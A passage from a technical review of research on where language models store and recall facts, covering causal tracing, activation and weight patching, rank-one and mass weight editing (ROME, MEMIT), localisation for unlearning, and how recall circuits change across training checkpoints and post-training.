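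Some facts may be stored in these attention heads. Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a token of the subject to the answer in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. Feed-forward layers at the last position also produced the answer for 31.3% of prompts. Early feed-forward layers therefore have a large role in this account, but they may not be the only place where facts are stored.

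### When the relation and the subject take effect

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, confirmed the order of the last two steps in four newer models by copying the vector at the last position from one prompt to another. Copying it from a prompt about France's language into one about France's capital gives "French" once the relation has taken effect. Copying it from a prompt about Japan's capital gives "Tokyo" once the subject has taken effect. Agarwal looked for the first layer at which more than 40% of the copies worked, and kept working at the next tested layer:

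| Model | Layers | Relation takes effect | Subject takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

Raising the threshold from 40% to 50% shrinks the gap from 12 layers to 4 in Llama-3.2-3B, although the order stays the same in all four models. Only three of the eight prompt types require facts about the world. Others require plurals or past tenses, so the result may reflect how these models handle requests in general.

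The subject's information is present well before it takes effect at the last position. When Agarwal copied the vector at the subject's own position instead, the answer changed in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers. In late layers it changed in only 2% to 4%, because the needed information had already reached the last position.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found that answers became readable at a similar depth. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict the right option of a multiple-choice question from the vector at the last position. On two knowledge tests, the probe's accuracy rose through the middle-to-late layers in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. On two reasoning tests, it stayed close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common option, except in Qwen. Despite the title, they did no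 causal tracing and make no causal claims.

In Qwen2.5-7B, that contrast is large for only one of the two knowledge tests. The probe beat the guessing strategy by 69 percentage points on that test and by 22 on the other, compared with 18 and 11 on the reasoning tests. The prompt also lists the possible answers, so the probe detects a choice between options, and its results may be weak evidence of how a model recalls an object that the prompt doesn't mention.

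Facts that change over time complicate the three steps. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) changed the year in a prompt instead of the subject, for example from "In 2016" to "In 2024". In Llama-2 and Mistral, attention added the year to the subject's vector in layers 6 to 15, and feed-forward layers 16 to 19 then selected the right office-holder. In Llama-3.1, recovery appeared at the last position and grew gradually from 4% at layer 13 to 97% at layer 31.

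*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found both routes in four models. One passes through the subject, and the other runs directly from the year to the last position. Their contributions add together, and the models use both on most prompts.

### Minimal paths through the layers

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers the subject's own vector has to pass through. In their freezing test, called lock, this processing ended on average at layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B. A second operation, isolate, identifies which earlier layers the computation needs.

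Take "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". The researchers also run the prompt with Bill Gates as the subject, which gives "English", and save the activations. The search then goes as follows:

1. Feed the embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly into a later layer, and fill the skipped layers with the activations for Bill Gates.
2. If the model no longer answers "German", try a shorter jump. Keep the longest jump that works, say to layer 4.
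3. Start again from the output of layer 4 and find the next longest jump, say to layer 8. Stop when locking the latest output is enough to produce "German".

The layers that remain form a minimal path. On average, a path had 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen3, counting the embedding as the first. This makes it unlikely that one layer looks up the whole fact. Gaps were more common in Qwen3, where 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer, than in Llama, where 33.1% did and the average path skipped 0.7 layers. A typical Llama path runs through the first few layers in order.

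Another test shows that the subject's vector at the end of a path does not always contain everything the answer needs. Hochman and colleagues put the final vector of each path into all later layers, but replaced the subject's vectors in the earlier layers with those for the other person. Llama then answered 44.5% of the prompts incorrectly, and Qwen3 answered 56.1% incorrectly. For about half of the facts, earlier layers must already have passed something useful to later positions. The lock test cannot detect those transfers because it leaves them intact.

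The early average of 4.6 is compatible with Agarwal's much later layer 20 for the closely related Llama-3-8B, because Lock measures when the subject's position has finished contributing to recall, while Agarwal measures when the result starts to determine the output at the last position.

### Alternative paths

Hochman and colleagues then continued the search beyond the layer that lock had identified and found a different working path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen3. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper. On average, they had 9.5 steps and ended at layer 13.9 in Llama, and had 10.5 steps and ended at layer 18.1 in Qwen3. For about a third of the facts, the start of one path could be combined with the end of the other.

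The authors caution that the model may never use these alternatives in a normal run, and that they could be leftovers from training. During the search, the skipped layers process Bill Gates while the path processes Angela Merkel, which would not happen with a real prompt. The late layers may recall the fact only because the search has removed the early result.

The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the researchers instead filled the skipped layers with a frozen copy of the latest Merkel vector, the paths ended at layers 17.7 and 20.9, but their length hardly changed. The greedy search always takes the longest jump and can miss other paths, so the share of facts with an alternative could be higher than 80%.

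Both paths could rely on a single stored copy of the fact. Each could produce a vector that identifies Merkel, and the same later weights could then supply "German". The experiment shows that the model can process the subject in more than one way, but it does not show how many sets of weights store the fact.

### Tracing individual experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Restoring the whole layer's output therefore doesn't show which expert mattered. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) traced the experts separately in two such models.

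They added noise to the subject and restored feed-forward outputs at the last position of the prompt. They then measured the logit difference between the right object and a wrong one, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33. They selected a layer and an expert using 128 facts and tested both on another 128.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. Restoring layer 44 of 48 raised the logit difference by 0.90. Expert 69 in that layer contributed 0.46, about half of the increase and 0.40 more than the average of the other active experts. Its contribution depended on the particular fact, because inserting the expert's activation from a different fact changed the logit difference by −0.03. Restoring this expert never made the right answer the model's top choice.

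Mixtral 8x7B, which has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token, gave a different result. The best layer was 19, but the selected expert did worse than the other active ones. The router's chosen pair did better than random pairs, so the effect came from the pair rather than from one expert. Lu and colleagues could not identify the cause of the difference between the two models because they tested only those two, which differ in both training data and design.

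Expert 69 in Qwen3 may help turn an already recalled fact into a word rather than store it, because the experiment changed only the last position and layer 44 is close to the output. The experiment did not test the earlier site at the subject, where Meng and colleagues expect feed-forward layers to supply the fact. Lu and colleagues say that their effects do not identify where knowledge is stored.

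### From an activation to the weights behind it

All the methods in this section share a problem because they change activations rather than weights. A restored activation contains the results of everything that fed into it, so restoring a late component's activation can bring the answer back even when an earlier component recalled the fact.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose layers 1 to 10 each store one fact, and each adds 1 point to the right answer's score when a prompt requires its fact. Layer 11 stores no facts, but it amplifies any answer that reaches it by adding another 2 points.

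For the fact in layer 4, restoring that layer's output brings back all 3 points, because layer 11 then amplifies the restored answer. Restoring only layer 11's output brings back 2 points. The other nine facts don't depend on layer 4, so restoring layer 4 brings back an average of only 0.3 points across all ten facts, compared with 2 points for layer 11. Causal tracing would therefore show one sharp peak at layer 11, even though it is the only layer that stores none of the facts.

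Holding the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, as Meng and colleagues did, would not expose the mistake, because earlier layers lose most of their effect when layer 11 cannot amplify the answer. The test correctly identifies a step that recall needs, but that step can be amplification rather than storage.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, address this by copying weights instead of activations. They copy one component's weights from a fine-tuned model into its base model and measure how much of the fine-tuned model's internal state this restores. The components whose weights carried the change tended to be in shallow layers, while attention heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and passed on their signals. Sun and colleagues studied instruction following, so their result does not show how often the same separation occurs for facts. For facts, researchers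 have mostly edited the weights directly, and the layers where these edits work best often differ from the ones that causal tracing selects.

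## Editing weights to test where facts are stored

If a model stores a fact in a particular layer, changing that layer's weights should be the best way to change the fact. Some researchers rely on this inference when they use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, and others when they treat a successful edit as proof that they found the right layer. But the inference failed in the main experiment that tested it fact by fact.

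### A rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact by changing one feed-forward matrix. ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as an associative memory like the one in the two-fact example. Changing the capital of France to Lyon takes three steps:

1. Find a key k* for the subject. Run texts that end in "France" through the model, record the vector that enters W at that token, and average over 50 short random openings.
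2. Find a value v* for the new answer. Search for a vector that makes the model answer "Lyon" when it replaces the layer's output at "France". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "France is a" close to what they were.
3. Change W so that it returns v* for k* and disturbs the other stored keys as little as possible.

Only the third step changes the weights, and it has an exact solution:

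W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The difference v* − Wk* is the error that the old matrix makes on the new fact. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys already in the memory. Nobody can list the keys that pretraining stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

The factor C⁻¹ limits how much an edit changes other facts. Suppose the key for France is (1, 0) and the key for Italy is (0.6, 0.8), so that their dot product is again 0.6, and the memory already returns "Paris" and "Rome" exactly. Then C⁻¹k* is (1, −0.75). Its dot product is 1 with France's key and 0 with Italy's, so the edit installs "Lyon" without changing "Rome". A correction along France's key would have changed Italy's answer by 0.6 times as much as France's. Real layers have too many overlapping keys to separate them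 completely, so the formula only keeps the total disturbance to other facts small.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it still gave the correct object the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the new object more probable in 100% of cases, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

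They then tried the edit at different layers and token positions. It generalised best at the last subject token around the 18th layer, close to the peak from causal tracing. They took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. But both peaks are averages over many facts, so they can agree even if the two methods disagree about each fact.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

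ROME edits one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. They used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J for editing, counting layers from 0. For each fact, MEMIT finds the vector that would produce the new answer when placed at the last subject token after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between this vector and the current one, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every layer makes its full share of the change, all six contribute equally. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer because the edit alters the input to the next.

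Within a layer, MEMIT writes all the new facts together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ contains the new keys, R contains the errors that the old matrix makes on them, and C₀ summarises the old keys. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the methods is that ROME forces the matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the squared error and so can accept some error on one fact to reduce the error on others.

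After MEMIT edited 10,000 real-world facts into GPT-J, the model answered 96.7% correctly, up from 26.4%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row instead lowered accuracy from 26.4% to 21.0%.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues spread the edit across six layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes are more robust. Their success shows that those layers can together hold a new fact, but not that pretraining had stored the old fact there.

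### Causal tracing does not predict the best layer

In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the inference on individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured, for each fact and layer, how much of the answer's probability came back when they restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers. They then used ROME to install a false object at layer 6 (the usual choice, counting from 1) and, separately, at eight other layers between 1 and 28. Their measure of success was the rewrite score:

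Rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

P is the probability of the new object, so an edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, though it should have been positive if the inference held. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

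The 94.7% probably reflects mostly ROME's failure at the last layer, since its average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. That left little variance for tracing to explain. Rephrased prompts give a fairer test. With them, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

The result could also arise if the model spread each fact so widely that an edit to almost any layer changed part of it. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

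### Fact Forcing

Causal tracing recovers the true answer after noise is added to the subject, whereas an ordinary edit makes the model give a false answer when the subject has no added noise. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks to see whether this mismatch explained the result. In Fact Forcing, the task closest to causal tracing, they added noise to the subject's embeddings and changed the weights until the model gave the true answer anyway. They also tried erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer.

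The table gives the share of variance in rewrite scores that each factor explained:

| Task | Editing method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install a false fact | ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Install a false fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% |
| Erase a fact | ROME | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Fact Forcing | ROME | 42.2% | 0.4% | 42.5% |
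| Fact Forcing | Fine-tuning, one layer | 69.7% | 10.4% | 72.4% |
| Fact Forcing | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

A relation does appear in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing adds about 3 points. Hase and colleagues attribute it to the noisy input, because changing the task in other ways made little difference. This makes sense, since restoring an activation and training a layer on noisy subjects both supply information that the noise removed. Tracing adds at most 0.3 points with any of the four editing methods in Erasure, the task where a fact's location ought to matter most.

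Even for Fact Forcing, they recommend ignoring a fact's own trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer, because the layer predicts success much better. They still see some value in causal tracing, which on average points to the same region and helped show that the last subject token is a good place to edit. However, later edits generally did less damage to what the model knew about the subject's other properties. Including this damage in the overall score shifts the best layers slightly towards the middle.

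### Edits succeed in many places

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble*, instead chose weights by using gradients to estimate how much each parameter contributes to the right answer. They then trained only the top-scoring parameters, about 1% of the model. In Llama 2 7B, this installed between 97.8% and 99.5% of the new facts on three datasets.

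They also compared edits in different layers and in different matrices within a layer. Accuracy was high for many of these edits, including those to attention matrices. Editing the second feed-forward matrix, which ROME also edits, gave the best overall results, but editing some other matrices preserved more unrelated answers. Despite its high success rate, the method could also change many unrelated predictions. On a dataset of recent facts, only 37.6% of them stayed the same.

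Li and colleagues conclude that models store facts in a more distributed way than earlier work assumed. They also found that locating weights for 200 facts, about a quarter of the dataset, worked as well as doing so for all of them, and suggest that models store similar facts in similar places. Both results would also follow if an edit could work without being made where the fact is stored.

*SCAN* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores after 1,000 sequential edits, using a method that chooses where to edit by searching for important components within layers. In Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, these components clustered in shallow layers and in middle-to-deep layers. Because the paper compares whole editing methods, the high scores could come from how the method edits as well as where it edits.

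### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

One explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose layer 17 stores the capital of France and adds 3 points to the score of "Paris". An edit to layer 6 that adds 5 points to "Lyon" would change the answer, even though layer 17 still adds 3 points to "Paris". Hase and colleagues propose something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't test this hypothesis, and they note that it would be surprising because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

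An edit can also change the answer by altering a step that recall depends on. If certain attention heads carry the capital from "France" to the end of the prompt, changing those heads changes the answer, even though the vector at "France" still contains "Paris". An edit to an earlier layer could also make the vector for "France" resemble the one for "Japan", and later layers would then supply "Tokyo" with their own weights unchanged.

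A successful edit shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that the layer stores the fact. Resetting fine-tuned layers to their earlier weights partly avoids this problem, because it removes the changes made by fine-tuning without adding new ones.

Inferring a fact's location from an edit is safer in a model with a separate, addressable memory than in an ordinary transformer, which has no built-in address for a fact. In the models in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), one memory block had a weight of 0.93 to 0.98 when the model looked up a fact, and intervening on the wrong block left recall intact.

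### Does localisation help to remove facts?

If an edit only overrides a fact, the old answer should come back when someone rephrases the question or trains the model a little further. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Mechanistic Unlearning* to compare localisation methods in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest.

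They separated the enrichment layers, which they call fact lookup, from the later extraction components. Using a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained probes on each layer and selected the feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. They then fine-tuned only those layers and compared the result with fine-tuning the same number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing or by attribution patching, a fast approximation of causal tracing.

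In one test, the model had to forget every basketball player's sport. The table shows how often it still answered "basketball" for those players, first in the format used for unlearning and then in multiple-choice questions:

| Trained components | Original format | Multiple choice | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
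| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Causal tracing did much worse here than no localisation, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. Editing the fact-lookup layers worked better than editing the whole model, but by a smaller margin. Because the model had to forget all the basketball players, it could also have passed this test by never answering "basketball" for anyone.

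A second experiment closes the loophole by editing the model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 chosen athletes and leaving the others alone. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited using the other localisation methods. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the old knowledge came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Training the whole model or randomly chosen components was also competitive on this test.

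CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they selected the feed-forward layers that most affected the answer through the extraction components. Edits to these layers again carried over best to multiple-choice questions. They learned little from the retraining test, because the model recovered no more than 7% of the facts under any method.

Guo and colleagues attribute their results to causal tracing picking extraction components, which leaves the stored knowledge in place. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that their edits are more robust. Probes could still read the old sport in the early layers after edits guided by causal tracing, and much less after edits to the lookup layers. But they had chosen the lookup layers by where probes became accurate, so editing those layers was always likely to affect the probes. They also edited CounterFact facts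 with a learned mask that switched off weights. With causal tracing, the mask removed nearly equal shares of the extraction components' feed-forward weights (0.15%) and the lookup weights (0.13%).

Others doubt that localisation helps with unlearning at all. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that restricting an update to particular parameters indicates effective removal. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody knows which weights really hold a fact that a model learned in ordinary training, a difficulty that affects all of this work.

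They therefore trained invented personal details into weights chosen in advance, in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and checked whether unlearning methods changed the right ones. Their precision score is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the correct set shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515. One of the three was AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT. A simple method given the locations of the correct weights scored 0.915.

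That simple method also removed the email addresses more durably. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and then prompted them repeatedly, the simple method's model leaked the fewest of the targeted addresses. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well, despite changing mostly the wrong weights. The experiment also provides little evidence about which layers to choose, because the correct weights were randomly selected from nearly the whole model.

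## Comparing saved versions of a model during and after training

Developers usually save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can apply the same localisation method to several checkpoints to see whether the parts of the model that factual recall depends on have changed.

A common way to compare two checkpoints is Jaccard similarity. It divides the number of parts that both selections contain by the number that at least one of them contains:

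J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a method selects 100 attention heads at each of two checkpoints, and 50 of them are the same. The Jaccard index J is then 50/150, or 0.33, even though half of each selection is shared. Two random selections of 100 heads from 1,024 would share about 10 by chance, giving a J of about 0.05.

Early checkpoints are hard to analyse because the model may not be able to do the task yet. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. On three of its tasks, accuracy stayed near chance for most of pretraining, so removing components could hardly lower it measurably.

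### Heads and feed-forward layers during pretraining

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked 160 facts through the pretraining of OLMo-7B, which has public checkpoints. They used 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens, plus the final model, which had trained on about 2.7 trillion.

Causal tracing would have taken too much compute for so many checkpoints. The analysis instead started from each output token and worked backwards through the network, keeping only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. This gives each token a circuit, the set of heads and feed-forward layers that contributed to it. The method changes nothing in the model, so it doesn't show whether the model would still answer correctly without a given head or layer.

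They then gave each part a role, based on how often it appeared in the circuits for certain tokens:

- General: all tokens of the sentence, averaged over all facts.
- Entity: only the tokens of the subject and the answer, averaged over all facts.
- Relation-answer: only the answer tokens, averaged over the facts of one relation, such as capitals.
- Fact-answer: only the answer tokens of one fact.

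A head qualified for a role if its average exceeded 0.1, and it received the broadest role it qualified for. This threshold is low. The dataset has 19 capitals, so a head that contributes to just two of them averages 0.105, which is enough to count as a relation-answer head.

Between the first checkpoint and the final model, the number of heads with any role grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99. General heads were the most consistent over time and fact-answer heads the least. Even at the last checkpoint before the final model, the set of fact-answer heads had a similarity of only 0.2 with the final set. If the two sets were about the same size, they shared roughly a third of their heads.

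The last checkpoint before the final model comes at 838 billion tokens, with more than two-thirds of pretraining still to go. The low overlap shows that many heads changed roles at some point in that stretch, but it doesn't show how often they did, although Hakimi and colleagues take it as a sign of frequent role changes.

Feed-forward layers looked much more stable. Most of the 32 kept a general role, although many switched to a relation-answer role around the time accuracy passed 80%. The layers from the middle of the network upwards hardly changed roles.

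This stability is weak evidence that stored facts stay in place. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons, and training could completely change which ones a fact depends on without changing the layer's role. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that large units tend to look general. They also used a threshold of 0.9 for feed-forward layers instead of 0.1, so the two kinds of component are not directly comparable. And because they chose facts that the final model knows well, the study can't show what happens to facts that a model learns and later loses.

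### Learning new facts about known and unknown people

Continued pretraining trains an already pretrained model on new text, again by predicting the next token. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used it to teach invented biographies of 50,000 people to four small models, ranging from GPT-2 small to the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5. Each biography gave a birth date, city, university, major and employer. About a fifth of the people had the names of real celebrities, which the models had probably seen before, and the rest had invented names.

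At each checkpoint, they searched for a circuit, a set of connections between parts of the model. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the right answer's lead over a wrong one and kept the strongest, which in GPT-2 small were 8,000 of 32,491. They tested each circuit by checking how often it placed the right answer in the top ten without the rest of the model.

The models learned the new facts about celebrities faster than those about invented people, both in the circuits and in the full models. Ou and colleagues conclude that models learn facts more easily when they relate to existing knowledge. The names may also have contributed to the difference. Each invented name combined a first, middle and last name from shared lists, so many of the names partly overlapped, which probably produced similar keys and so more interference. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of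 overlapping names from the benefit of already knowing the person.

The circuits also changed in two phases. To measure how concentrated a circuit is, Ou and colleagues calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

P(e) is connection e's share of the total importance. Four equally important connections have an entropy of 2 bits, but if one of them has 70% of the importance and the others 10% each, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. In all four models, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The change came after epoch 7 of 25 in GPT-2 small and epoch 4 of 15 in GPT-2 medium, but after the first epoch in the two larger models. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

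During the early phase in the GPT-2 models, heads that take information from the subject appeared in the middle and deeper layers, where there had been almost none. The structure then stayed fairly stable while accuracy rose quickly. Ou and colleagues call this a deep-to-shallow pattern, in which the deeper layers first learn to extract answers and the lower layers then add more information about each subject.

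The evidence for the deeper layers is direct, since the new heads are visible there. The evidence for the lower layers is mostly that accuracy improved while the circuit's structure changed little. Better feed-forward weights in the lower layers would explain this, but so would better weights in the extraction heads. Freezing one group of layers after the early phase would help distinguish between these explanations.

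Their results also suggest that facts of different frequencies share much of the same circuit. Circuits found using facts about people who appeared only once in the training data worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as circuits found using facts about the frequently mentioned people. Accuracy on the rare facts was still poor. A circuit can therefore be the right one for a type of question but lack enough information to answer a particular question of that type.

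### Do the circuits settle?

Ou and colleagues report that the circuits became steadily more similar to the final checkpoint's circuit, and infer that they stabilise as the model learns. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, used the same circuit method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They found that similarity to the original circuit dropped sharply in the first epoch and kept falling, and concluded that training keeps rewriting the model's circuits.

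These two measurements could come from the same process. If a circuit of ten connections replaces one of its original connections in each of ten epochs, its similarity to the final circuit rises from 0 to 1 while its similarity to the original falls from 1 to 0. The rise looks like convergence, and the fall looks like constant rewriting. Similarity between neighbouring checkpoints would be a better test of whether the circuit settles, because it should approach 1 if it does.

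One result from Ou and colleagues is harder to explain by steady drift. In GPT-2 small, they took the sets of connections from before and after the turning point and tested each set at every checkpoint. All the sets performed about equally during the early phase, but by the end of training those from after the turning point performed 54% better on average, so the choice of connections around that point mattered.

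The two studies also differ in how well the models retained facts. Accuracy in Ou and colleagues' models rose and then levelled off. Mousavi and colleagues trained their model for 100 epochs on the Wikipedia pages of 100 people and places. Its accuracy on questions about them peaked at 37% to 38% in epochs 3 to 5, then fell to between 20% and 23%.

One possible reason is that Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small additions to selected matrices, only on the query and value matrices of attention. The feed-forward weights therefore never changed. If facts normally go into feed-forward layers, they had to go somewhere else in this setup. The texts, learning rates and questions also differed, so it is hard to tell how much this restriction mattered.

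Further training can change an existing circuit. When Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on a second set of biographies, more than 60% of the circuit's connections changed. This is a large change, since two random selections of the same size would differ in about 75% of their connections. Replaying some of the earlier biographies reduced forgetting.

### True and false statements before and after post-training

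Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example instructions and answers, and a model that has gone through all the stages is often called an instruct model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and instruct models with their base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

They paired a true statement with a false one that differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model saw four examples and then labelled a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced the vector at one layer and token position with the corresponding vector from the true statement, and measured how far the output moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token position to map where the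 replacement changed each model's output.

The table shows the correlation between each base model's map and the map of its post-trained version:

| Statements | Llama instruct | Llama SFT | Mistral instruct | Mistral SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City is in a country | 0.9923 | 0.9962 | 0.9896 | 0.9841 |
| City is not in a country | 0.9853 | 0.9947 | 0.9878 | 0.9675 |
| One number is larger | 0.9969 | 0.9978 | 0.9838 | 0.9738 |
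| One number is smaller | 0.9805 | 0.9855 | 0.9970 | 0.9863 |
| Spanish word means an English one | 0.9945 | 0.9975 | 0.9959 | 0.9877 |
| Spanish word does not mean it | 0.9822 | 0.9792 | 0.9861 | −0.0775 |
| Facts from the fine-tuning data | 0.9978 | 0.9969 | 0.9985 | 0.9974 |

The negative value comes from a model that could not do the task. It gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% for false statements, so patching could change little.

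Du and colleagues conclude that post-training has little influence on where models store knowledge. The maps are clearly similar, but the correlations overstate the similarity. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero. If most positions are then zero in both maps, the correlation will be high even if the remaining values disagree. For example, suppose two maps have 100 positions, 90 of which are zero in both. Five others are 1.0 in the first map and 0.8 in the second, and the last five are 0.8 in the first and 1.0 in the second. The two maps rank the nonzero positions in opposite orders, yet their correlation is 0.97. In the real maps, single values differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after excluding the model that failed the task.

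Some of the agreement also follows from the task itself. Replacing the subject's vector in the first layers turns "Seattle" into "Paris" before the model has processed it much, so any model that has learned where Paris is should then answer "TRUE". Replacing the vector at the end of the prompt in the last layers copies a nearly finished answer. Two models that can do the task will therefore agree in these regions, wherever they store the fact. Information also moved from the subject to the end of the prompt at similar layers in both models, which is more informative.

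The facts from the fine-tuning data don't show where post-training stores new facts either, because they include statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", which the base models must have learned in pretraining. The study supports the narrower claim that post-training leaves the route for checking familiar facts mostly unchanged.

### Patching between models

Activation patching can also use two different models, copying an activation from one checkpoint into the same layer and position of another. This works best if one checkpoint came from the other or both had the same starting point, because their vectors then tend to encode information in similar ways. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes an early example, in which Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking entities rather than replacing it.

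Du and colleagues used this method to check whether the base model's vectors still work after post-training. Copying the vectors for a true statement from the base model into the post-trained model almost always moved the answer towards "TRUE". Copying in the other direction often failed. They infer that post-training keeps the old representations and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

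A hybrid of two models can also behave in ways that neither does alone. *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied how models judge texts rather than how they recall facts, inserted a fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at layer 12. This moved the base model's score to −0.48, past the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04. Sun and colleagues point out that patching activations between models shows where information takes effect, which may not be where the weights responsible for it are.

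*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) tests which fine-tuned weights are sufficient to recall a fact by swapping them into the pretrained model, one component and token position at a time. For example, the model can use its fine-tuned feed-forward layers only while it processes the last token. If it then recalls a fact from fine-tuning, those layers are sufficient at that position.

### Two values for one fact

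Training data often contradicts itself. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied what happens when a model learns two values for one fact. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other.

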